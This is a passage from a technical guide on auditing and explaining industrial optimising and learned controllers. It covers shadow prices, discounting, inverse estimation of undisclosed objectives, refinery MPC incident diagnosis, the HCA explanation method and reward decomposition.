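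The owner can compare these prices with the repair costs. If each start costs €0.15 in repairs, raising the cap would lose money, because each extra start would save only €0.13. Lowering the cap to 30 would save money, because avoiding each start would cost only €0.07. The cap of 45 makes sense only if each additional start does more harm than the last, as it would with motors that overheat. With only a cap, the controller counts no cost for the starts below it. If it also counted €0.15 per start, it would choose B, which uses 30 of the 45 permitted starts.

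The same calculation applies to any limit that affects the controller's choice. Optimisation theory calls the result the limit's shadow price, or Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) multiplier. Naagarajan and colleagues note that it can be above zero only when the limit is binding. A cap of 100 starts has a shadow price of zero, since even C makes only 90. Because there are only four policies, raising the cap gives a different shadow price from lowering it, whereas in a smooth problem the two values would normally be equal. An MPC controller's solver calculates shadow prices at every step, and they help explain the controller's decisions.

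### Discounting and slow wear

In a learned controller, the discount factor also affects the exchange rates between goals. At the earlier factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, a cost 12 hours away is 144 steps away and keeps $0.99^{144}$, or about 23.5%, of its weight. A cost one week away is 2,016 steps away and keeps less than two billionths. If a worn compressor were going to fail in one week at a cost of €1 million, the failure would count for about 0.16 cents in today's decision.

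A vendor can therefore truthfully state that the reward includes the full cost of repairs, even if wear has no effect on the policy's actions. The auditor should ask how large the penalty for wear is and whether the reward subtracts it at each start or only at failure.

The discount factor also distorts the exchange rate between two goals when their costs fall at different times. Some cooling plants start a chiller at night to make ice, which saves electricity the following afternoon. With a charge of €0.15 for a start at 2 a.m., the saving at 2 p.m. has to be €0.64 larger to justify the start, because the controller discounts the saving but not the charge. The ratio of the weights would give €0.15, less than a quarter of that amount.

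A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the distortion. The factor would have to be about 0.99966 for a penalty one week away to keep half its weight. Training usually becomes slower and less stable as the factor approaches 1, so designers tend to penalize wear early instead.

Most MPC controllers have no discount factor, but they leave out everything after the prediction horizon, except what the cost on the final state represents. If the horizon is six hours and there is no such cost, damage that appears after seven hours carries no weight in the controller's decisions.

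### Estimating an objective the vendor does not disclose

All these calculations need the weights. If a vendor refuses to disclose them, the auditor can try to estimate them from the decisions in the controller's log. Inverse optimisation searches for the objective under which the logged decisions would have been optimal or nearly optimal, given the limits. Inverse RL does the same for decisions that are meant to maximise a discounted sum of rewards.

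An auditor can do a version of this by hand for the compressed-air station. Suppose the auditor knows from the log that the controller runs B, and also knows the results of the other three policies and the €2 price of low pressure. Then the price of a start must be between €0.117 and €0.389, because at any other price the controller would have run A or C.

Real plants have far too many alternatives to list, so Dixit and colleagues let a program search for them. They estimate the costs by solving

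$$\min_{c,\;\varepsilon\ge 0}\;\sum_i \varepsilon_i+\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c^{\top}x_i-c^{\top}\tilde{x}_i\le \varepsilon_i \;\text{ for every feasible } \tilde{x}_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the recorded decision in case $i$, $\tilde{x}_i$ is any alternative within the limits, and $c$ contains the costs to be estimated. The variable $\varepsilon_i$ measures how much more the recorded decision costs than the best alternative. The term with $\lambda$ pushes unnecessary costs towards zero, and a further condition on $c$ rules out the useless answer that every cost is zero. The program estimates the costs from a short list of alternatives. It then solves the planning problem with those costs, adds any better alternative it finds to the list, and repeats. It stops when no alternative beats a recorded decision by more than $\varepsilon_i$, when the estimates stop changing,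 or after a set number of rounds.

At Dow, human planners choose how long a production unit makes each of eight products before switching to the next. The researchers interviewed a planner and listed seven costs that might matter. One was the cost of holding stock, four covered stock that was too low or too high at the start or end of a production run, and two covered irregular cycle lengths and gaps in production. The researchers randomly split 70 past plans five times, each time estimating the weights on these costs from 50 plans and testing them on the other 20. The estimated weight on holding stock was zero, and the weight on having too little stock was much larger than the weight on having too much.

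The researchers then asked an expert planner to review seven conclusions they had drawn from the model. The planner confirmed five and rejected two. One rejected conclusion was that planners balance gaps in production against stock levels. The planner said that planners hardly ever leave the plant idle on purpose. The past plans contained a few short gaps, for unknown reasons, so a model with a very high weight on gaps would not have fitted them. Missing information in a controller's log can cause a similar error. If the log doesn't record that a compressor was out for repair, the estimate may attribute the lack of starts to a high weight on avoiding them.

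Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, estimate the weights of a controller rather than a person. They approximate the plant near one operating point with a linear model. Then they search for the weights on squared errors and squared control effort that best reproduce the logged behaviour. To test the method, they simulated an MPC controller with known weights, 0.3 and 0.1 on the errors of two states and 1 on each control input. From 30 runs of 30 steps each, they estimated the following weights on the two errors:

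| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Estimated, horizon of 10 steps | 0.265 | 0.112 |
| Estimated, horizon of 5 steps | 0.014 | 0.041 |

With the longer horizon, the estimates are close to the programmed weights. With the shorter one, the weight on the first error is about one twentieth of what the engineers programmed, and the order of the two states is reversed. A controller that looks only five steps ahead behaves as if it had different weights. Porcari and colleagues found that the estimated weights reproduced its behaviour better than the programmed ones did when they used each set in a controller that plans over the whole run, so the difference is not an estimation failure. In a test on an inverted pendulum, the estimates also depended on the angle at which the controller held the pendulum, though the programmed weights did not change.

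An auditor should therefore not accuse a vendor of using the wrong weights just because the estimates differ from the approved weights. The estimates are evidence of the exchange rate at which the plant actually runs, within the operating conditions that the log covers. That rate may matter more than the approved weights to the people who pay for electricity and repairs.

### Why several objectives fit the same log

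Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward of every state, never changes which policy is best. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents. The auditor can remove the ambiguity of scale by giving electricity its real price and expressing everything else in euros. Amin and Singh also note that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal. Such a reward fits any log, so estimation methods have to exclude it.

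A missing limit is more serious. Suppose the compressed-air station has a cap of 45 starts that the vendor has not mentioned, so the log shows D every day. An auditor who fixes low pressure at €2 a minute and looks for the start price that fits best will get €0.117, with an unexplained excess of €0.75 a day. The excess is a sign that something is missing, but it disappears if the auditor also lets the price of low pressure vary. The log then fits perfectly with €0.50 a minute and €0.15 a start, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the vendor has undervalued pressure. Naagarajan and colleagues argue that inverse methods emphasize objectives and typically miss the limits behind a controller's decisions. The auditor should include every limit from the register in the estimation and ask the vendor about others.

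Even with all the limits known, a log cannot show when a reward charges for something. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study policies that choose actions at random but favour the better ones. They prove that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for every reward of the form

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $T$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\lambda$ sets how random the policy is, and $v$ can be any function of the state. With 100 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy reveals 400 of them, because the probabilities of the five actions in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 are free.

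Suppose a compressor's controller has a discount factor of 0.99, and consider two possible rewards. The first charges €0.15 for every start. The second charges €0.15 for every stop, plus €0.0015 for the step in which the compressor starts and for every step in which it keeps running. Each run has the same total discounted cost under both, so they lead to the same policy, and nobody can tell from a log of that policy which reward produced it. But if the discount factor were 0.999, a start followed by a very long run would still cost €0.15 under the first reward and almost €1.50 under the second.

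### Experiments that narrow the choice

Even if the station runs B under the same conditions for ten years, the price of a start could still be anywhere between €0.117 and €0.389. To narrow this range, the auditor has to change the conditions so that the remaining candidates lead to different decisions.

If the controller reads the electricity tariff as an input, changing the tariff is a good first test. If the auditor raises it by 50% and the four policies otherwise perform as before, the switch points move to about €0.192 and €0.806. A controller that changes to C prices a start below €0.192, while one that stays with B prices it higher. The auditor then lowers the tariff to 20% below its normal level, which moves the switch points to about €0.087 and €0.222. A controller that runs B in both tests must price a start between €0.192 and €0.222. Where the vendor allows it, the auditor can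 run these tests on a copy of the controller to avoid affecting the plant.

Each test narrows the range of possible exchange rates. Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can freely choose how the environment responds to actions, a small number of experiments can remove all but the harmless ambiguity. This number grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. In a plant, the experimenter can choose from only a few safe changes. When choices are restricted in this way, they show that picking the available experiment that reveals the most about the reward at each stage is nearly optimal.

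The states that the plant visits matter as well. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, analyse controllers that, like MPC, plan ahead and apply only the first action. They assume a linear plant with a known model, quadratic costs, a known horizon and no limits. The action is then always a linear function of the state plus a constant,

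$$u=Mx+b$$

so a log can never reveal more than $M$ and $b$. With one measured state and one manipulated variable, these are two numbers, and nobody can recover three unknown weights from them, however long the log is.

Jin and colleagues also prove that a new observation adds no information if its state lies in the affine hull of the earlier ones, which is the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through them. Suppose a controller measures pressure and flow, and in normal operation the pressure always falls in proportion as the flow rises. All the observations then lie on one line, so a year of them provides no more information than two different ones, apart from helping to average out noise. To learn more, the engineer has to create a combination off the line, such as high flow at high pressure, within the plant's safe range. Every objective that fits the log predicts the same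 actions on the line, so the ambiguity matters only when the plant leaves it.

An estimated objective can be useful even if it is inexact. In a simulation with two states, Jin and colleagues estimated the weights from eight observations of a controller with a horizon of 10 steps. They then shortened the horizon to 4 steps and predicted the controller's actions in 1,000 new states. The average error was 0.16, compared with 0.70 for a method that copied the old relation between states and actions. But their analysis excludes limits, which determine many of the decisions in most industrial MPC controllers.

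These methods also need a model of the plant, which the auditor may not have. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the model with measurements from a second experiment, in which a test signal drives the plant's inputs. The signal has to be persistently exciting, meaning varied enough to reveal how the plant responds to every input. On a working plant, the operators have to agree to have valves and setpoints moved for a while.

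Changing the tariff or the operating conditions may not work for estimating a learned controller's exchange rates, because a trained policy, unlike an MPC controller, does not re-optimise when conditions change. If its training never included a high tariff, its response to one may not be optimal for any reward, and an exchange rate estimated from that response would be meaningless.

The auditor can instead ask the vendor to retrain the controller with the same undisclosed reward but a different discount factor, or in a simulator of a sufficiently different plant. Cao and colleagues prove that two such policies can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which they are. For example, the auditor could compare policies trained with discount factors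 of 0.99 and 0.999 to tell whether the reward penalizes starts or running time. The proofs assume that the auditor knows the complete policies and how the plant responds to each action, so in practice the result will be an estimate.

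## Explaining a decision by an optimising controller

In January 2020, a controller at the Burnaby Refinery in Canada suddenly cut the feed rate of a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The controller normally pushes the feed rate to its upper limit. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2022) uses the incident to show how an engineer can find the reason for a feed cut.

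The controller has 108 variables. Some are manipulated variables (MVs), which it sets, some are measured disturbances, and 64 are controlled variables (CVs), which it keeps within limits. Elnawawi and colleagues plot them on a dynamic constraint map, with a row for each variable and a column for each minute. Each cell's colour shows whether the variable was free, at its upper or lower limit, out of service, or given up because the controller could not satisfy every limit. They then remove every variable whose status did not change around the time of the cut, leaving about 30.

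In the controller's model, the feed rate affects 11 of the remaining CVs. One of these, the pressure difference across the de-ethaniser (a downstream column that removes ethane), had risen sharply just before the cut. The controller had been adding steam to the column for several hours to keep the ethane content of the bottom product and a temperature near the bottom within their limits. The extra steam drove up the pressure difference, and the controller cut the feed to bring it down. The plant's engineers thought the most likely physical cause was a lighter crude oil and a build-up of ethane.

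The map is quick to read, but the filter can remove the cause of the decision. Operators sometimes tighten a limit because an instrument is faulty, then forget to restore it. A limit that has been too tight for weeks doesn't change status during the incident, so the map leaves it out, though it may be the reason the controller had no better option than cutting feed. An engineer should therefore also compare all the current limits with their normal values.

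The explanation so far covers a limit and a chain of events, but not how much the limit worsened the objective or why the controller cut feed instead of taking another action. To find out, the engineer reads the shadow prices of the binding limits, works out which MV is holding which CV at its limit, and solves the problem again with one limit relaxed or one action forbidden.

### Deriving the shadow prices

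At an optimum, no small permitted move can lower the objective function. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that when the limits are equations, a weighted sum of their slopes must exactly balance the slope of the objective function. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers, or shadow prices. For limits such as a maximum pressure, the multipliers also cannot be negative, and each multiplier is zero unless the solution is at its limit. Together with the limits themselves, these are the KKT conditions.

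In December 2025, Siang and O'Connor applied them to the linear program that sets the steady targets in a two-stage industrial controller. The program chooses the changes in the MVs, $\Delta u$, that minimize the cost $c^{\top}\Delta u$ within the limits. The controller's model is a gain matrix $G$, which gives the eventual change in each CV when an MV rises by one unit, so the CVs change by $G\,\Delta u$. The balance of slopes, called the stationarity condition, is then

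$$c-G^{\top}\lambda-\mu=0$$

where $\lambda$ contains the shadow prices of the CVs and $\mu$ those of the MVs. Siang and O'Connor follow the commercial software in giving each variable a single signed price. It is negative at an upper limit and positive at a lower one, and its size is the saving from relaxing the limit by one unit.

Most of these prices are zero, because most of the variables are not at a limit. Each CV held at a limit uses up one free MV, so there are equally many of both. If 12 of a controller's 30 MVs are at their own limits, for example, the other 18 are holding 18 CVs at theirs. The engineer can therefore keep only the rows of $G$ for the binding CVs and the columns for the free MVs. This leaves a square matrix, the active gain matrix $G_A$, and the condition becomes $c_u^{\top}=\lambda^{\top}G_A$, where $c_u$ contains the costs of the free MVs. If $G_A$ has an inverse,

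$$\lambda^{\top}=c_u^{\top}G_A^{-1}$$

The shadow prices therefore depend only on the costs of the free MVs and the gains between those MVs and the binding CVs.

### An example with two MVs

Siang and O'Connor work through a small case in which MV1 costs 12.5 per unit and MV2 costs 0.1. Both costs are positive, so the program lowers both MVs as far as the limits on the CVs allow. CV1 may move by 0.7 in either direction and CV2 by 27. (A third CV never reaches its limits, and the MVs have none.)

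The inverse of the active gain matrix, with a row for each MV and a column for each CV, is

$$G_A^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}-6.5094 & 0.0814\\ 251.4239 & 9.3572\end{bmatrix}$$

Inverting it again gives the gains. Lowering MV1 by one unit raises CV1 by 0.115 and lowers CV2 by 3.09. Lowering MV2 by one unit lowers CV1 by 0.001 and CV2 by 0.08. The program lowers MV1 by 6.8 and MV2 by 76.7. This puts CV1 at its upper limit and CV2 at its lower limit, and saves about 92.1.

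The shadow prices are

$$\lambda_1=12.5\times(-6.5094)+0.1\times 251.4239\approx -56.2$$

$$\lambda_2=12.5\times 0.0814+0.1\times 9.3572\approx 1.95$$

Raising CV1's upper limit by one unit would save 56.2, and lowering CV2's lower limit by one unit would save 1.95.

The two shadow prices are in different units, so the much higher price for CV1 does not show that its limit matters more. One unit is most of the permitted range of CV1, which is 1.4 wide, but only a small part of the range of CV2, which is 54 wide. Widening each range by a tenth would save about 7.9 for CV1 and 10.5 for CV2. An engineer who ranks limits by their shadow prices should first multiply each price by a change that the plant could realistically make.

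### Which MV holds which CV

An operator who asks about feed is asking about an MV, whereas these shadow prices belong to CVs. Siang and O'Connor connect the two by leaving the sum above unfinished. Each shadow price is a sum of one term per free MV, and they put the terms into a contribution matrix:

$$W=\operatorname{diag}(c_u)\,G_A^{-1}$$

In the example, the column for CV1 contains −81.37 and 25.14. If the upper limit of CV1 rose by one unit, the program would lower MV1 by another 6.5 units, saving 81.37. It would also have to raise MV2 by 251 units, at a cost of 25.14, to keep CV2 at its lower limit. The difference, 56.2, is the shadow price.

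The signs in $W$ depend on whether the CV is at its upper or lower limit, so Siang and O'Connor reverse the sign of every column whose shadow price is positive. A negative entry then always means a saving. They then divide each column by the size of its most negative entry, which removes the units.

| | CV1, sign corrected | CV1, scaled | CV2, sign corrected | CV2, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MV1 | −81.37 | −1 | −1.02 | −1 |
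| MV2 | 25.14 | 0.309 | −0.94 | −0.92 |

The most negative entry in a column marks the MV that would save the most if the limit were relaxed. Here, MV1 has the most negative entry for both CVs, but each MV can be paired with only one CV. The method therefore chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total of scaled entries. It pairs MV1 with CV1 and MV2 with CV2, because that gives a total of −1.92, compared with −0.69 for the opposite pairing. For larger controllers, a standard assignment algorithm finds the best set and excludes any pair whose entry is zero.

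The engineer can now tell the operator that MV1 can't go any lower because CV1 is at its upper limit, and that MV2 can't because CV2 is at its lower limit.

The pairs summarise the solution, but the program never calculates them. If the cost of MV2 changes from 0.1 to −0.05, the best targets for both MVs stay the same, but the totals become −0.54 and −1.15. The pairs therefore swap, and the operator would get a different explanation of the same action. Siang and O'Connor show that in a two-by-two case where the same MV is the preferred pairing for both CVs, the pairs swap when the cost of the other MV changes sign. An audit record should therefore contain the binding limits and shadow prices as well as the pairs.

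Siang and O'Connor also ran the method on an industrial controller with 30 MVs and 63 CVs, for every minute of a 200-day period. For each MV, three entries covered more than 99% of the time. Each entry was either a pairing with a CV or a status such as "at its own lower limit". One MV was paired with the same CV 99.4% of the time. Another was at its own lower limit 55.5% of the time, which an engineer should look into because an MV at its limit can't control anything. A third was paired with an unusual CV for 0.001% of the time, or about three minutes.

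To judge such a table, the engineer needs to know which pairs the designers intended. In a distillation column, for instance, steam usually controls the purity of the bottom product. If the table instead pairs steam with the pressure difference across the column, the column may be flooding, and the operator can see why the controller is cutting steam.

The largest controllers they tried had 65 MVs and 65 CVs. The scaling method described here gave pairs that made engineering sense more consistently than the other ways of scaling the matrix. They don't report how often it did, and they note that there is no accepted set of correct pairs to check against. The evidence is the judgement of experienced engineers, including the method's inventors.

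### How costs choose the action

A second incident at Burnaby, in September 2019, shows why an explanation should include the costs. The controller repeatedly lowered the temperature at the outlet of the riser, the chamber where hot catalyst cracks the oil. The pressure difference across the valve that feeds catalyst into the riser was at its lower limit. This limit exists because oil flowing backwards through the valve could cause an explosion.

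According to Elnawawi and colleagues, the controller had three manipulated variables that could keep the pressure difference up. The first, the difference in pressure between the reactor and the regenerator, where air burns deposits off the catalyst, was already at its limit. Of the other two, riser temperature and feed rate, the costs in the linear program made temperature the next choice.

A good explanation of a single decision gives both the limit that forced the controller to act and the price that made this action the cheapest. "The valve's pressure difference is at its safety limit" is true, but it leaves out the trade-off, in which the costs led the controller to lower the temperature and keep the feed. An operator has no reason to dispute the limit, but an engineer may well dispute the costs, which somebody has to update when feed and product prices change.

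### Solving the problem again

Shadow prices describe the effects of small changes. To find the effect of a larger change, the engineer modifies the problem and solves it again. Because the model, limits and costs are all available, each counterfactual takes one more run of the solver and doesn't disturb the plant.

One version forbids the action and solves the problem again. If the operator in the two-by-two example wants to keep MV1 where it is, the program lowers MV2 by 337.5, until CV2 reaches its lower limit, and saves 33.75 instead of 92.1, so moving MV1 is worth about 58.3. In the refinery, the engineer would fix the feed rate at its old value and solve again. The new solution might use less steam and leave too much ethane in the product, or the program might have to give up the limit on the pressure difference. Either result would show the operator what the feed cut achieved.

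The other version relaxes a limit. Based on the shadow price in the example, raising the upper limit of CV1 by one unit would save 56.2. Suppose we add a limit that stops MV2 from rising more than 50 units above its starting value. Raising the CV1 limit lets MV1 fall and MV2 rise, but MV2 reaches its own limit once the CV1 limit has risen by about half a unit. Raising the CV1 limit further saves nothing, because lowering MV1 any more would push CV2 below its lower limit. The total saving is about 28, half of the estimate from the shadow price.

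Relaxing one limit at a time can also miss the cause. If limits on the de-ethaniser and a downstream compressor both required the same feed cut, relaxing either one alone would leave the feed rate unchanged, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. When several limits bind, relaxing them in pairs is also worthwhile.

### Where shadow prices mislead

Siang and O'Connor assume that the solution is non-degenerate, meaning that exactly as many limits bind as are needed to determine it. The assumption fails if two engineers enter the same pressure limit under different names and that limit binds. Suppose relaxing both copies by one unit would save 10. The solver may report shadow prices of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5, all of which satisfy the KKT conditions. Yet relaxing only one copy would save nothing.

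A solution is also degenerate when two corners of the permitted region cost the same. In the two-by-two example, this happens when the cost of MV2 is about 0.324. At 0.32, the shadow price of CV1 has shrunk from 56.2 to about 0.9, although its upper limit still determines the targets. At 0.33, the program moves CV1 to its lower limit and raises MV1 by 2.4 instead of lowering it by 6.8. A limit with a low shadow price costs little but can still have a large influence on the action.

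**Soft constraints.** When a controller can break a limit at a fixed penalty per unit, the shadow price can't be higher than the penalty. If keeping a room cool would cost €50 per degree-hour and the penalty is €20, the controller lets the room get too warm and reports a shadow price of €20. That figure is the penalty someone set, so it doesn't show how much keeping the limit would cost. Limits that a refinery controller abandons are even easier to miss. Elnawawi and colleagues describe how the program removes the less important controlled variables from the problem one by one until it finds a solution. A removed limit has no shadow price, so the engineer should check the list of abandoned limits before reading the prices.

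When a controller's nonlinear model makes its optimisation problem non-convex, the controller may settle on a plan that is only locally optimal. Its shadow prices are then correct for small changes around that plan, but a different plan, with other binding limits, might be better. This cannot happen with a linear program, where every local optimum is also a global one.

The shadow prices and the counterfactuals both come from the controller's own model of the plant, which may be wrong. In the example, raising MV2 by one unit raises CV1 by only 0.001, which is so small that it would be hard to measure. If the true figure were 0.002, the shadow price of CV1 would be about 45 instead of 56. Solving the problem again can't reveal the error, because the solver would use the same wrong gain. The explanation would describe the controller's calculation accurately but be wrong about the plant. The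 only way to find the error is to compare past predictions with what the plant then did.

### When the reason is in the forecast

An MPC controller plans ahead, so it may also act to avoid breaking a limit hours later, as the greenhouse controller did when it started cooling at 22 °C. LIME and SHAP leave that limit out of their explanations because they test how the action changes when the inputs change slightly, and the limit is a fixed part of the controller rather than an input.

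Researchers nevertheless continue to adapt these methods to MPC. In *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024) proposed calculating how much each input variable contributes to a controller's action. In *ExAMPC*, Allamaa, Patrinos and Son (2025) applied SHAP to a trained copy of an MPC controller for cars.

Hierarchical Causal Abduction (HCA), which Naagarajan and colleagues published in May 2026, instead looks for the reason inside the optimisation problem. It combines several kinds of evidence:

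- A knowledge graph records the physics as arrows with signs, such as "sunlight raises temperature" and "ventilation lowers temperature". HCA follows the arrows backwards from a limit to find what could be pushing the plant towards it.
- The KKT multipliers show which limits bind, now or later in the plan. Solvers often return tiny multipliers for limits that don't bind, so HCA ignores any below a threshold.
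- An algorithm called PCMCI searches about three months of past data for delayed effects, for example that the heating tends to come on two hours after the outdoor temperature drops.
- Counterfactual solves test the result. HCA relaxes the suspected limit and solves again. If the controller's first action changes and the new plan breaks the original limit, HCA accepts the limit as the cause.

HCA then checks five possible reasons in a fixed order: a binding limit, a lack of feasible alternatives, a violation that the action prevents, a cost saving of more than 5%, and a match with past patterns. It reports the first that the evidence supports. A language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, turns the evidence into text only after this step.

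In one example, a greenhouse controller turns on the heating at 5:30 on a cold morning. LIME attributes this to low temperatures inside and outside. HCA's explanation is that without heating, the greenhouse would cool to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below the minimum of 18 °C. The second explanation is much more useful because a grower can check the forecast and question the minimum.

However, HCA's text calls 18 °C a "minimum safety constraint". In the paper's description of the greenhouse, the hard safety limit is 14 °C, and 18 °C is the lower edge of a comfort band, which the controller may leave at a penalty. The mistake is easy to make because HCA labels every action caused by a limit as "safety". The difference is important to an operator because few people would overrule a controller that is protecting a safety limit, but a grower might accept half a degree below the comfort band for a lower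 heating bill.

The fixed order hides trade-offs in the same way. If HCA finds a binding limit, it gives that as the main reason without examining why this action had a lower cost than the others. In the riser incident, it would presumably report the valve's pressure difference and leave out the costs that led the controller to choose temperature over feed. Naagarajan and colleagues say that showing trade-offs between goals is future work.

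### How well HCA performed

Naagarajan and colleagues tested HCA on a greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in chemical engineering. The greenhouse controller was simulated with real weather data, while the building data were recorded in operation. The paper also describes the Tennessee Eastman data as real, but the dataset it cites has "Simulation Data" in its title.

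The main measure was answer correctness, which scores from 0 to 1 how much an explanation overlaps in meaning and facts with a reference that people had prepared, so a score of 0.478 doesn't mean that 47.8% of the explanations were right. Faithfulness is the share of an explanation's statements that the current state or the KKT multipliers support.

| | Greenhouse | Building | Tennessee Eastman |
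|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness, LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| Answer correctness, HCA | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Answer correctness, HCA after calibration | – | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Faithfulness, HCA | 0.312 | 0.000 | 0.092 |

HCA scored higher than LIME in all three plants, though not by much in the chemical process. Calibration, which sets the multiplier thresholds separately for each plant, more than doubled HCA's scores. The paper presents this as a rise from 0.478 to about 0.88, but the first figure is for the greenhouse and the second is for the other two plants. The greenhouse has no calibrated score because its comfort bands are penalties in the objective and have no multipliers. HCA finds the cause there by removing one penalty at a time and solving again. So there is no evidence yet that HCA can score close to 0.88 on a controller whose important limits are soft, as they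 are in many buildings.

HCA's faithfulness scores look alarmingly low. Naagarajan and colleagues explain that the measure covers only the present, so a statement about the forecast counts as unsupported even if the forecast caused the action. This explains a low score well but a score of zero less convincingly, because statements supported by the multipliers also count as faithful, and HCA is meant to base its explanations on the multipliers. A simple method that copied the controller's data into its text scored 1.000 for faithfulness in the greenhouse but only 0.357 for correctness. Neither measure tests whether the stated reason determined the action, which is what an auditor means by a faithful explanation. The counterfactual solves come much closer to testing this, so an auditor should ask for their results along with the text.

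The researchers also removed one source of evidence at a time. In the greenhouse, answer correctness fell by 32% to 37%, whichever source they removed. In the chemical process, removing the knowledge graph or the multipliers lowered correctness by less than 4%, and removing the search for delayed effects slightly improved it. An engineer who installs HCA may therefore not need every part. Experts take one to two weeks to build the knowledge graph by hand, and the search needs one to three months of data, so it makes sense to test first whether they help in that plant.

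The language model doesn't determine the reason for a decision, but it affects what the reader learns. In 67 greenhouse cases, the first cause named was correct 90% of the time in text written by GPT-4o and 71% of the time in text generated from a fixed template. The template did better on some other measures. The structured evidence should therefore stay available next to the text so that an engineer can check the text against it.

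HCA sometimes misidentifies an action based on a forecast as a reaction to current conditions, which is the error it was designed to avoid. Naagarajan and colleagues report that the rate of this error reached 45% in the greenhouse, 30% in the chemical process and 15% in the building. They attribute it to the search for delayed effects, which gives more weight to recent changes than to forecasts and has too few examples of rare events such as cold snaps.

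Finally, four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated HCA's explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. Agreement between the raters was low, at 0.26 on clarity and 0.12 on accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They were more consistent when comparing methods, and preferred HCA to LIME 68% of the time for identifying the root cause and 62% of the time for helping with decisions. None of the seven is described as a plant operator, so the ratings don't show whether HCA would help an operator decide whether to accept the feed cut.

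## Explaining a decision by a learned controller

An engineer can explain a learned controller's decision by estimating what each action is worth to each goal, simulating the alternatives, or testing how the action changes when the inputs change. A learned controller has no optimisation problem to re-solve with one limit relaxed, and no shadow prices to read.

### One value for each goal

Many RL methods learn an action value $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of rewards if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. A controller comparing two actions with values of −5.2 and −4.9 will choose the second, but an operator can't tell from those two numbers how much energy each action would use or how much wear it would cause.

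Reward decomposition keeps the goals apart. If the reward is a sum of terms, one for each goal $c$, the training program can learn a separate value $Q_c$ for each term, and the sum of these values ranks the actions:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) adapted this idea to explain decisions. Researchers had previously used it to speed up training.

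Suppose the controller of a compressed-air station has to decide whether to start a second compressor. Its values below are invented and already include the weights.

| | Energy | Service | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | −4.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −5.2 |
| Wait | −3.1 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −4.9 |
| Wait minus start | +0.9 | −1.4 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

Waiting scores 0.3 higher overall. The last row, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation, shows that waiting reduces energy use and wear but worsens service.

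A reward with ten terms would give a row too long to read at a glance, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It includes the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. To find this set, the engineer adds up the advantages from the largest down until the sum exceeds the total disadvantage, here 1.4. Energy contributes only 0.9, and wear brings the sum to 1.7, so the set includes both. The explanation also includes the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of these advantages necessary. Without wear, the smaller advantage, 0.9 would remain. The disadvantage in service exceeds that by itself, so it is the only one included. The engineer can tell the operator that the controller is waiting because the savings in energy and wear together outweigh the worse service, and that neither saving would be enough alone.

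The minimal explanation can omit a term that matters. If the reward had a fourth term, for noise, and waiting were worse on it by 0.1, the minimal explanation would not change, even though noise would have reduced the margin by a third. An audit record should therefore contain the full row.

The row also shows how close the decision was. If the service weight is multiplied by $k$, starting becomes the better choice once $1.4k$ exceeds 1.7, which happens when the weight is about 21% higher. The energy weight would have to fall by a third to have the same effect, and the wear weight by 37.5%. An engineer who doubts this decision should therefore check the service weight first.

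However, the 21% figure holds only if the value estimates stay fixed, and retraining would change them. The values for waiting describe what happens if the controller waits now and then follows the policy it learned with the old weight. A policy retrained with a higher service weight would probably start the compressor sooner after the wait. Suppose the service weight rises by 25%. With the old estimates, starting has the higher total, at −5.25 against −5.30 for waiting. But suppose that after retraining, the values for waiting are −3.6 for energy, −1.0 for service at the new weight and −0.6 for wear, while those for starting stay the same. Waiting then totals −5.20 against −5.25 for starting, so the retrained controller still waits.

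### Making the values describe the same policy

The values for the different goals can explain a decision only if they all describe the same future. Juozapaitis and colleagues ensure this with their training rule. After the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches state $s'$, the program moves each $Q_c(s,a)$ towards

$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+}),\qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a')$$

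where $r_c$ is the reward for goal $c$ and $a^{+}$ is the next action with the highest total. Every goal uses the same $a^{+}$.

An earlier method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), calculates each goal's value as if the next action were the best one for that goal alone. In the compressed-air station, the energy value would then describe a future with the compressors off, and the service value a future with all of them running. No policy can achieve the sum of these two values.

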